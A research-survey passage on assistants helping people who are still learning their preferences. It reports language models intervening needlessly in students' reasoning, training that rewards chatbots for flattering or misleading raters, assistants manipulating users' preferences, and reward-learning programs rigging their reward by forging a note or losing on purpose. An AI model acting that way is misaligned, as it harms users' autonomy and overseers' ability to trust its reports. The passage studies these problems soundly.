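An assistant can suggest an option and let the learner decide instead of overriding them. If the learner refuses, the suggestion does little harm, but they also learn nothing from it.

In the tea and coffee game without a preparation cost, an assistant that made each drink once and then stepped back secured a total of 14 over 15 days, whichever kind of learner it had. Suppose it instead lets the learner pick the first drink, then offers the other one every morning until they accept it once. A neutral learner accepts only if the first drink was bad, and averages 14.5. A pessimistic learner who accepts on day k averages 15 − k/2, because half their drinks are good through day k and all of them are good afterwards. The table is a new calculation that assumes the pessimist accepts each offer with a fixed probability.

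| Chance that a pessimist accepts an offer | Pessimist's expected total | Suggesting beats forced trials if the chance of a pessimist is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 10.6 | 13% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 7% |

Suggestions work nearly as well as overrides for a pessimist who is fairly willing to try things, and everyone else can avoid a pointless trial by refusing. They don't work for someone who always refuses.

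### A learner who gives new things a chance

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies suggestions to a learner who is very willing to try them. It is motivated by services such as TikTok and Yelp, which record what people click on but can't easily measure how much they enjoyed it. In each round, the assistant suggests one of K options, and the learner accepts or refuses it. A learner who accepts receives a random reward, but the assistant sees only whether they accepted.

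The learner keeps an average result for each option and puts a margin of error around it. For an option they have accepted nᵢ times, out of n acceptances in total, the margin is

√(2α ln(ρn) / nᵢ).

The constant α measures how tolerant the learner is, and ρ can vary with their confidence in the assistant. When α and ρ both equal 1, the bonus is the same as in the standard upper confidence bound rule. The learner refuses an option only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of some other option's range, so they refuse only what seems clearly worse than something they have already tried.

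This learner never refuses an untried option, because its range is unlimited. That makes them very different from the pessimistic tea drinker, and the results below don't cover people who turn down unfamiliar things. The learner is also slow to refuse bad options. If the two desk layouts gave them good days at exactly the expected rates of 70% and 50%, they would first refuse layout B after about 1,600 days at each.

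### Why early refusals mislead

Accepting a suggestion is weak evidence of what the learner wants, because they may like the option or may only be unable to rule it out yet. Refusing it means they are confident something else is better, although the assistant can't tell which option they are comparing the suggestion with.

That confidence can be misplaced. Suppose two options have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, one option is better by 0.5 on average, and the learner has tried each once. Both margins are then about 1.18, so the learner will refuse the better option if its one result was at least 2.35 below the other's. This happens about 2% of the time when the rewards are normally distributed. An assistant that discarded the option after that refusal would never offer it again.

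Refusals become more reliable as the learner gains experience. The learner can wrongly refuse the best option only if the top of that option's range is below its true value, or the bottom of the other option's range is above that other option's true value. Each error has a probability of at most 1/(ρn)^α, where n counts acceptances of every option because the margins widen as the total grows. With the standard settings, the chance of a wrong refusal is therefore at most 2/n, or 20% after ten acceptances and 0.1% after 2,000. The assistant can make refusals more reliable by first getting the learner to accept many suggestions of any kind.

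Yao and colleagues build their algorithm on this idea. In its first phase, the assistant gives the learner experience:

1. It suggests each option in turn, dropping any that the learner refuses, until the learner has refused every option once.
2. It then puts all the options back and suggests one repeatedly until the learner refuses it, before moving on to the next. After a refusal of every option, it starts another cycle.
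3. It stops when the learner has accepted N₁ suggestions in total. It keeps the number of acceptances for each option but discards none of the options.

In the second phase, it acts on refusals:

4. It suggests whichever remaining option the learner has accepted least often.
5. It permanently discards an option at the first refusal, and continues until only one is left.

After a "no" in the first phase, the assistant only tries something else for now, while a "no" in the second phase makes it rule the option out. The first phase produces relatively few refusals. The learner refuses an option only when its average is well below another's, so each complete cycle must lower the highest average by some minimum amount. Yao and colleagues prove that the number of cycles therefore grows only about as fast as √N₁.

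### How long the first phase must last

The second phase contains K − 1 refusals. If each has a chance of at most 2/(ρN₁)^α of being wrong, the assistant can limit the total chance of error to δ by choosing

N₁ = (2K/δ)^(1/α) / ρ₀,

where ρ₀ is the smallest value ρ can take, and K replaces K − 1 for simplicity. For ten options with α and ρ₀ equal to 1, this is 20/δ. The assistant needs 400 acceptances for a 5% chance of error and 2,000 for a 1% chance. The requirement depends heavily on the learner's tolerance, as these figures for ten options show.

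| Tolerance α | Acceptances for δ = 0.05 | Acceptances for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,789 | 13,375 |
| 1 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 |

A more tolerant learner shortens the first phase, but lengthens the second because they take longer to refuse anything.

The number of trials would grow only as ln(1/δ) if the assistant saw the rewards. Cutting the chance of error from 5% to 1% would then take about 1.5 times as many trials, while here it makes the first phase five times as long when α is 1. Yao and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can avoid this. For any algorithm, they construct two problems with different best options in which the learner gives the same answers with probability at least 2δ, unless the assistant collects nearly 1/δ acceptances. The assistant then has to guess which problem it faces, because without seeing the rewards it can't apply a stricter test than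 the learner does.

The argument for the formula is incomplete because it uses a probability bound for a day fixed in advance, although the learner is more likely to refuse after a run of bad luck. The simulations suggest that this matters little. With 20 options, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm found the best option in all 1,000 test problems, after an average of 4,017 suggestions. Track-and-stop, a leading method for visible rewards, needed 3,223 but was right only 94.7% of the time. Suggesting all the options equally often and choosing the one accepted most often worked 47.6% of the time.

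The formula may make the first phase far longer than necessary. For learners with α = 0.8, 100 options and δ = 0.01, the full first phase led to 238,579 suggestions in total. A much shorter one reduced the total to 8,660 and still found the best option 99.9% of the time. Yao and colleagues leave the ideal length open.

In another test, learners answered at random 10% of the time. The assistant then discarded an option only after several refusals (12 with 20 options and δ = 0.05) and was right 97.4% of the time.

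Hundreds of acceptances may be reasonable for a video service if each "option" is a type of video, as Yao and colleagues propose, but not for desk layouts that take a day to try. The algorithm is also designed only to identify the best option, with no guarantee about how much the learner enjoys the suggestions along the way.

### Learning from a choice between two options

Treating every option separately wastes information when options resemble one another. Someone who has worked at several bright desks can judge a new bright desk fairly well, but may know little about a dark one. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each option by a list of d features and gives the learner a hidden weight for each feature. An option's average reward is the weighted sum of its features. The learner doesn't know the weights and estimates them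 from experience, with more error for features they have rarely encountered.

In each round, the assistant proposes two options and the learner must take one. The assistant keeps a region of possible weights, shaped like a stretched ball. From the learner's choice, it can infer roughly which side of a dividing line the true weights are on, so it cuts off part of the region and draws a smaller one around the rest. Before each cut, it checks whether the learner has enough experience for their answer to be reliable. If not, it uses the round to give them experience and doesn't count their choice as evidence. The 2021 algorithm uses the same principle, but here the assistant applies it to each comparison.

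In the pairs that build experience, the two options lie in opposite directions along the combination of features the learner knows least about, so either choice teaches them something about it. This works even for the pessimistic learners the model allows for, because they can't choose a familiar option. But it also weakens the person's ability to refuse, since they can turn down one option only by accepting the other, and the assistant selects the pair.

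Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than about d²T^(1/2 + γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is between 0 and 1/2, and it is larger for people who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. Halving the bound on average regret takes about four times as many rounds if γ is close to 0, 16 times as many if it is 0.25, and about 1,000 times as many if it is 0.4. At 1/2 there is no guarantee, because the person's own estimates may never improve. The proof also requires a dense range of options, so it might apply to choosing a desk height but not to choosing between tea and coffee.

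### When people simply follow advice

Both algorithms assume that learners judge each suggestion by their own experience. If people accept whatever the assistant proposes, the assistant learns nothing from their acceptances. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) shows how this can happen even when everyone is fully rational. In its example, a navigation app has data on today's traffic, while local drivers know lasting facts about the roads, such as which are dangerous. The app can learn those facts only by observing when drivers ignore its advice.

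The trouble begins when the app becomes fairly good. Suppose it estimates that one road is normally better than the alternative by 0.5, but a local driver knows the true figure is 0.7. Today's traffic changes the road's advantage by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which only the app can measure. The app recommends the road if 0.5 plus the traffic effect is above zero.

If the app recommends the road, the driver can infer an average traffic effect of +0.51, so the road seems better by 1.21 and he takes it. If the app advises against the road, he infers an effect of −1.14, so the road seems worse by 0.44 and he avoids it. He would obey either way for any true figure between −0.51 and 1.14, so the app learns almost nothing from his obedience and its mistake persists.

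Komiyama and Noda prove that under such advice the total loss grows almost in proportion to the number of drivers. They fix this by adding a third message, which tells the driver that the app estimates the two roads to be about equal. In the example, the app might send it when its estimate for the day is between −0.1 and 0.1. The driver can then infer a traffic effect of about −0.5, and he takes the road only if its normal advantage exceeds 0.5. When he takes it, the app learns that its estimate was too low. With this message, the expected total loss stays below a constant, however many drivers there are. In one simulated setting, the loss was 99% lower than with plain recommendations.

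These drivers already have the private information the app needs, so a free choice is enough to reveal it. A learner's tastes are still forming, so their choice after the same message would reveal only their current estimate of what they like. Following suggestions blindly also affects learners differently, because they at least find out how good the options are by trying them. But the assistant can't tell what they found out until they begin to choose for themselves.

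### An experiment with human players

People do not seem to follow suggestions blindly, at least when they have already made a choice. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, asked 52 people to play six slot machines for 30 pulls. Each pull paid between 0 and 4 points, with fixed but unknown odds. In each round, the player named a machine, saw which one an adviser would pick, and then made a final choice. Everyone played once alone and once with each of four advisers:

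- an upper confidence bound rule
- a "horizon-aware" version of it, whose exploration bonus falls to zero by the last pull
- a mostly greedy rule, which picks at random 10% of the time
- a mostly random rule, which picks at random 90% of the time

Unlike the assistant in an assistive bandit, the advisers used the payouts. The four rules alone had average regrets of 23, 22, 36 and 40, while people alone averaged 23.

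The horizon-aware adviser produced the best teams, which did better than either the people or the adviser alone. But a better adviser didn't always make a better team. The standard upper confidence bound rule was only one point worse than the horizon-aware one when playing alone, yet its teams were six points worse. The mostly greedy rule was 13 points worse than the standard rule alone, but its teams were two points better, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. People trusted the standard and mostly greedy advisers equally. Pandya and colleagues call the six-point difference significant, but that is uncertain because the follow-up test they describe singles out only the difference between the horizon-aware and mostly random advisers.

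Players changed their pick to match the adviser's only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. The advice seems to have worked more slowly, by changing what they chose in later rounds. People took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the horizon-aware rule would have suggested when they played alone, and fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. An assistant that judges a suggestion by whether the person accepts it at once would miss most of this effect.

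When playing alone, 21 of the players tried nearly all the machines and then settled on one or two, much as the horizon-aware rule does. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware adviser, and average regret with that adviser fell to 16. In the second group, only 16% did best with it, while 39% did best with the mostly greedy adviser. Pandya and colleagues conclude that people may do better with an adviser that explores the way they do.

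This idea is promising but not yet well established. The researchers divided the groups by eye after the experiment, and the second group's average regret was about the same with both advisers. The players were also learning about machines that paid points, not about their own tastes. The experiment does show that an assistant should choose suggestions for their effect on the person's later choices, and that the best move for someone playing alone may not be the most helpful suggestion.

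Teams that outperform both the person and the AI working alone may also be unusual. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

### Language models that help too soon

An assistant that only makes suggestions can still interfere too much if it makes them before the person has had a chance to think. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested how often language models do this. They studied learning to solve problems, which differs from learning what one likes, and they used simulated students. A small language model played the student and worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, coding and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher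 and read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send a single message, which the student could see as it continued.

The four teacher models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, intervened on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. They often did so when no help was needed. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary produced broadly similar results.

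Teo and colleagues compared the models with 50 people, who acted as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them could step in as the reasoning appeared, like the models, while the others read all of it first. The teachers in the table are those who saw the reasoning as it appeared.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% of the time | 94% of the time |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
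| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% of the time | 72% of the time |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

Across all three subjects, the models' help improved the immediate answers. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of the cases where they intervened, and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. The benefit didn't reliably carry over to a new problem that required the same skill. Compared with starting fresh, a student who could see the earlier problem and the help it had received was 2 percentage points less accurate in mathematics, 4 points less accurate in code and 4 points more accurate in brain teasers. The differences were almost the same when the student saw its own unaided attempt instead. Teo and colleagues therefore found no lasting gain from the help, but didn't show that it harmed later performance.

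The simulated student's results also aren't much evidence of what people would retain. It had the earlier problem in front of it as text, while a person would have to remember the lesson and might lose the motivation to try. Brain teasers also differ from preferences, because a teacher can give away the answer to a brain teaser but can't tell someone whether they will like coffee.

Once the models could see the student's whole attempt and whether it was right, they stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. Before that, they seem to have intervened so often mainly because they couldn't tell whether the student needed help and treated that uncertainty as a reason to step in.

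### Acting, asking or waiting

In the one-off decisions of the off-switch game, an uncertain assistant had reason to defer to a well-informed person. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that a home assistant should also consider why it is uncertain. An assistant might put the chance that someone wants the blinds closed at 80% because that person closed them on most similar afternoons, or because most other people close theirs. The first reason gives it much better grounds for acting. The paper gives several examples of how the assistant's response might vary.

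| The assistant's situation | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| It has often seen this person's choice in the same circumstances | Act, if the action is low-risk |
| It relies mainly on what other people prefer | Suggest the action, or ask about the person's general preference |
| It knows the general preference but not what is happening now | Ask about the present situation |
| A sensor is temporarily unreliable | Wait for another observation |
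| It has plenty of data, but the person's choices still vary | Stop looking for one favourite, and rotate among acceptable options or pick the most reversible |

This is a proposal without an experiment, and few existing systems have the information it requires. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only 10 of the 50 works they reviewed modelled uncertainty about the person.

The proposal also assumes that the person can usually tell the assistant what it doesn't know. A learner who has never worked with the blinds closed can answer a question about them, but the answer is no more reliable than an early refusal. They would learn more by trying the assistant's suggestion to close the blinds for one afternoon, even if the conversation helped them form a view.

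Varying choices are ambiguous for the same reason. They may come from a person who is happy either way, or from one who is still comparing the options. In the second case, an assistant that stopped learning about the person's preferences would do so just as the choices were becoming informative. It could tell the two apart by continuing to watch, since a learner's choices should become steadier with experience, while those of someone who is happy either way should not.

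## Preferences that the help itself shapes

A person who is still learning what they want may be discovering what they like, coming to like what the assistant keeps giving them, or both. Either process can lead their choices to settle. The assistive bandit allows only discovery, because its rewards are fixed before the first round.

As a new example, suppose someone gets 0.7 units of enjoyment from a day of tea and 0.5 from a day of coffee, but their tastes follow their habits. After a month of either drink, they get 0.8 a day from that one and 0.4 from the other. An assistant makes them coffee for thirty days and then stops. They now make coffee for themselves and are glad of the help. By their new tastes, the month of coffee was better than a month of tea by 30 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 12, but by their original tastes it was worse by 30 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 6.

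The person's approval is no evidence that coffee was the right choice, because they would have been just as pleased with tea if the assistant had made tea all month. The override looks successful only because it changed the preferences they judge it by.

An assistant can't tell from habits alone which case it is dealing with. The pessimistic learner from the drinks game also keeps making whichever drink they were given first, although their taste never changes. A single cup of the other drink would correct that learner's mistake, but it wouldn't undo a month of acquired taste. A researcher could separate the two cases by serving tea to one group and coffee to a similar group for a month, then letting everyone taste both. If the groups still prefer different drinks, the month has changed what they like. An assistant that observes only one person can't run this test.

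### When the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of preferences that an assistant can change. Like an assistance game, it has world states s and actions a for the assistant. To these it adds:

- a set Θ of "cognitive states", which include anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as values, beliefs and moods;
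- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the assistant's action can change either;
- a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ.

The reward function a person has in one cognitive state can also score events that happen while they are in another. Someone can object today to something they know they would enjoy after a few drinks. If no single policy for the assistant is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach, the designer has to decide which state counts.

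In the main example, an assistant decides each round whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Ordinary Bob gives a score of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone. Here are the totals over ten rounds if he starts as his ordinary self, calculated for this report from those scores.

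| Whose judgment counts | Assistant always leaves Bob alone | Assistant always shows him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If the assistant is scored by Bob's judgment at each moment, it loses 100 in the first of ten rounds and gains 100 in each of the other nine. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist is then the best policy in any game of three rounds or more. If the assistant is scored by his judgment at the end, this is the best policy even in a one-round game, because his initial objection no longer counts.

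Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these standards. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each item by the user's judgment at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to judgment at the end, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Such training can reward the chatbot for flattering or misleading the rater.

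### Why the original preferences are no safe standard

An assistant that learns what a person wants at the start and ignores any later changes can keep the person from moving on from those first preferences, even though this approach seems safer because the assistant gains nothing from winning the person over. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories, and if he drifts back to his ordinary self, it will convert him again. Asking him periodically for his current preferences may not help, because by then he will usually ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

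Lock-in is a particular danger for someone who is still exploring. In a thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. Besides the team's score, the person gets θ for every onion they deliver and 1 − θ for every plate. Doing a job makes them like it more, because each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves it.

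Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates, and is about to carry an onion back from the other side of the kitchen, which would raise θ to a half. A robot that serves their original preferences has a reason to block them, because they would start to spend time on onions, which are worth nothing by those preferences. A robot that serves their preferences at each moment may instead block the plates until the person takes up onions, because someone who loves onions can earn 3 per soup, while someone who loves plates can earn only 1.

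When the reward was fixed, exploration could only improve the learner's knowledge, so the assistant had good reason to arrange it. In this kitchen, however, both robots interfere with the person's exploration to control what the person comes to like.

Serving the original preferences can also push someone into a life they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but never gets round to writing. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he becomes a poet he hates it, scored as −10 a round, but the assistant keeps urging him to write because the original Derek would have approved.

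### Eight standards compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an assistant might use, and none works well in every example. In one example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants to be nudged when she is tired in future. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the assistant to influence Diana but not Bob, but a standard based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

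The table shows what each standard recommends if Bob starts as his ordinary self, Diana starts tired and Derek starts out wanting to write.

| Whose judgment counts | Bob and Diana | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influence | Leave alone | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last round | Ignores all earlier objections |
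| The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Locks in early views and can make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have developed without the assistant | Leave alone | Influence | Gives up on helping them develop better judgment |
| The person at each moment, but the assistant may not change how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
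| The person now, looking one round ahead | Leave alone | Influence | Allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One cognitive state chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody must decide which state is right |
| Every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone | A single state can veto useful help |

The last standard, one of the paper's own proposals, accepts a policy only if, in every cognitive state they could reach, the person would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one that can't be improved by the standards of one state without becoming worse by the standards of another. This rules out every conspiracy theory for Bob, because his ordinary self would object, and every nudge for Diana, because her tired self would object.

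Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. A short horizon stops the assistant from using slow methods or accepting an early loss for a larger gain later, but it can also make it overlook later harm. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes readers distrust the service tomorrow, so only an assistant that looks past today has a reason to avoid it. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in one simple class of problems where the person can change once and never change back, the moment-by-moment standard favours the change over a long enough horizon whenever the average reward afterwards would be clearly higher.

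Someone might defend the moment-by-moment standard by saying that Bob's scores must be wrong. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the first exposure should score far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then make his scores more extreme too, and this could go on forever. The standard also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which is hard to establish. Philosophers, including Pettigrew, Paul and Sunstein, still debate what counts as welfare for someone whose preferences change.

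Rules that protect people from having their tastes manipulated can also stop them from finding out what those tastes are. A learner in the drinks game who has just discovered that they like coffee has gained a belief, and Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief shouldn't generally count as a change in the reward function. But current methods of learning rewards from behaviour don't separate the two, so they would treat the discovery as a new preference. An assistant that relied on these methods and wasn't allowed to change how a person develops couldn't serve the pessimist a first cup of coffee. The standard that gives every state a veto would also prevent the trial, because someone who has settled on tea and expects coffee to be worse would vote against it.

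### When an assistant can steer what it learns

A different approach is to ask whether an assistant that is learning what someone wants can affect the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that learn their reward function while already acting on it. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. A career in banking scores 10 on the banker's reward function, and a career in medicine scores 1 on the doctor's, because success is easier in banking. The child wants a high score on whichever reward function the parent names.

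If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child can only discover what it is. If the mother is certain to recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that distinguish these cases.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the program's experience merely helps it work out what those facts are. Let h be everything the program has done and seen, μ a possible world, and P(R | μ) the probability that R is the right reward function in that world. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed choice of P(R | μ) for which

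P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The program's actions can change h, and so how much it knows, but they have no effect on P(R | μ).

A process is unriggable if the program's plans can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. This is a weaker condition, because it prevents the program from shifting the average but allows other kinds of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is meant to be winning for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

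A process that fails even the weaker condition can lead to choices that are bad by every standard under consideration. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores 1. But asking the father would have scored higher on both reward functions, since asking earns nothing in itself and only asking the mother is penalised. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

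They also trained programs on a small grid version of the example, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 per move. The right career was the one the mother would name. One program adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and if it asked neither, it gave the two careers equal weight. The other used a corrected process in which only the mother's answer counted, and if it already knew her answer, it could act without asking.

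| What the parents would say | What the ordinary program does | Its true reward | Reward with the corrected process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and heads for the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
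| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the program already had the information that either parent would say "doctor". But its reward function gave half the weight to banking until it asked, so it scored higher by that function if it never received the answer.

The correction uses a counterfactual and works for any learning process. For example, a program told to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note an hour from now can forge the note. Forging it achieves nothing if the program is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had nobody switched the program on.

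The same test applies to the drinks. An assistant that must satisfy whatever taste the person has at the end of the month can choose that taste, just as the child chooses a parent. If coffee is easier to make, the assistant will serve coffee so that the person comes to prefer it. Even when the person's taste is fixed, an assistant that aims to fulfil the pessimist's later requests can determine them by choosing the first drink. The assistive bandit avoids this problem because the assistant's goal is the true reward θ, which it cannot change.

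A designer could apply the correction to the month of coffee by asking what the person would have liked if the assistant had never served them anything. That removes the incentive to create a taste for coffee. But it uses the preferences the person would have developed without help as the standard, which is the weakness Carroll and colleagues identified in their fourth option.

An assistant that people can correct can also influence the people correcting it. Armstrong and colleagues say that, for this reason, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Meeting their conditions for preventing this therefore means settling a great deal in advance, before the person being helped has discovered what they would want to say.

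### Preferences formed in conversation

Shopping assistants already deal with people who don't yet know what matters to them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a first-time hiker who asks for boots in a certain size, colour and price range. The hiker has no view on lug depth (the depth of the tread) because they have never heard of it. Asking about it is useless until somebody explains that it affects which ground they can walk on safely.

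Their model, CoPref, describes the person by a target item x* and a growing set Sₜ of features on which they have formed a preference by turn t. The preferred value of a feature is whatever value the target has. At the end of the conversation, the person compares the recommended items using only the features in their set. The assistant has three kinds of move, and features differ in which of them will work:

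- A clarifying question is enough for features the person already understands, such as price.
- An example helps with features people can judge only when they see them, such as the cut of a neckline.
- An explanation helps with features that require technical knowledge, such as the difference between two fabrics.

Examples and explanations also work for features in the first group. The assistant isn't told which features belong to which group, and the grouping varies from person to person.

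Saracay and colleagues checked these ideas with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, a participant could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% wanted both kinds. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

They then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. A language model talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. In the harder condition, GPT-5.2 had the best result in any category,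 56% for clothes, but it succeeded only 21% of the time for films and 6% for books.

GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when a question could reveal any preference, but 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation. All five models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered technical explanations, and none helped shoppers form preferences on more than 54% of the relevant features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions confirmed things the shopper had already made clear.

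When Saracay and colleagues replaced the item descriptions in GPT-4.1-mini's conversations with complete ones, its average success rose from 36% to 46%. The same model averaged only 24% in the published results when it was given the shopper's past ratings. The benchmark is a rough guide to real shoppers, because a language model plays the shopper and the program that identified which features a question referred to was right 74% of the time.

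Saracay and colleagues write that people construct their preferences during the conversation, but their model fixes the target item from the start. The assistant's moves determine which preferences a shopper becomes aware of but don't change them. If an example makes the shopper aware of necklines, they always find that they want the target's neckline, whichever sweaters the assistant showed. Formally, then, shoppers in this model discover their preferences rather than constructing them, and an assistant can't do well by talking them into wanting something else.

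The sweater study can't settle whether real people are like this. It counted a preference as formed when the participant wrote down any preference. Someone who saw three round necklines and one V-neck might have answered differently after seeing three V-necks. An experiment that showed different examples to different groups could measure this effect, much like the month of tea or coffee. If the effect is large, following the advice to show more examples also gives the assistant more influence over what people end up wanting.

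### Helping without estimating what someone values

An assistant might avoid some of these problems if it tried to increase the person's control over what happens next, rather than work out what they value. Researchers call this control "empowerment". *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares two robots helping a person who faces a hallway full of heavy objects. One carries the person to where it thinks they want to go, and the other clears a path and lets them walk.

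The empowerment of a state s is the largest amount of information that a sequence of the person's actions, A, can carry about the state S_T in which they end up T steps later:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If actions have predictable results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Opening a door counts for nothing if the person can't fit through it, or if it leads to a room they can already enter. Du and colleagues add this quantity, multiplied by a chosen weight, to whatever other rewards the assistant has, such as a reward for avoiding collisions.

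In the grid experiment, a simulated person is trapped by blocks that only the assistant can move. The experiment compared the empowerment method with an assistant that infers the person's goal from their movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
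|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both were stuck until time ran out. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block out of the person's way. The route is slower, though, because the assistant also clears paths the person doesn't need. Du and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the spread of the places a person could end up, with real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant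 learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed it successfully more often.

Counting reachable states becomes impractical in larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore measures how much the person's actual choices affect the future, instead of how much their best possible choices could. The total, called effective empowerment, is

E = expected Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

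where aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state and γ is the discount factor. A neural network learns to predict later states with and without knowledge of the person's action, and the assistant earns reward when that knowledge improves the prediction.

The paper also proves a link with ordinary reward. When the future counts for enough,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is the average reward the person earns, β measures how closely their choices follow their goals, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. But J is an average over every goal the person might have, with all mixtures of goals equally likely. The proof also assumes that the pair can reach every state. The guarantee says nothing about the particular goal this person has or will discover.

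In three kitchens from Overcooked, teams with this assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. Teams scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2 with an assistant that inferred rewards, and 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 with one that moved at random. The inference method did about as well as random movement in two kitchens and worse in the third, so beating it doesn't show that empowerment beats a good method of inferring rewards. The assistant's partner in these games was a program trained to imitate human players, and the empowerment method remains untested with real people.

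An assistant of this kind has no direct reason to want Bob's approval, since it is not rewarded when he is satisfied. The drawback for a learner is that they can have control over what they get without knowing what they would like. If the kitchen has tea and coffee, the pessimistic tea drinker can choose either. By the measure Du and colleagues use, that is one bit of empowerment, the most that two drinks allow. Forcing a cup of coffee on them would reduce it to zero for that morning. The assistant would therefore keep both drinks stocked but never serve the coffee, and the learner would do no better than they would alone.

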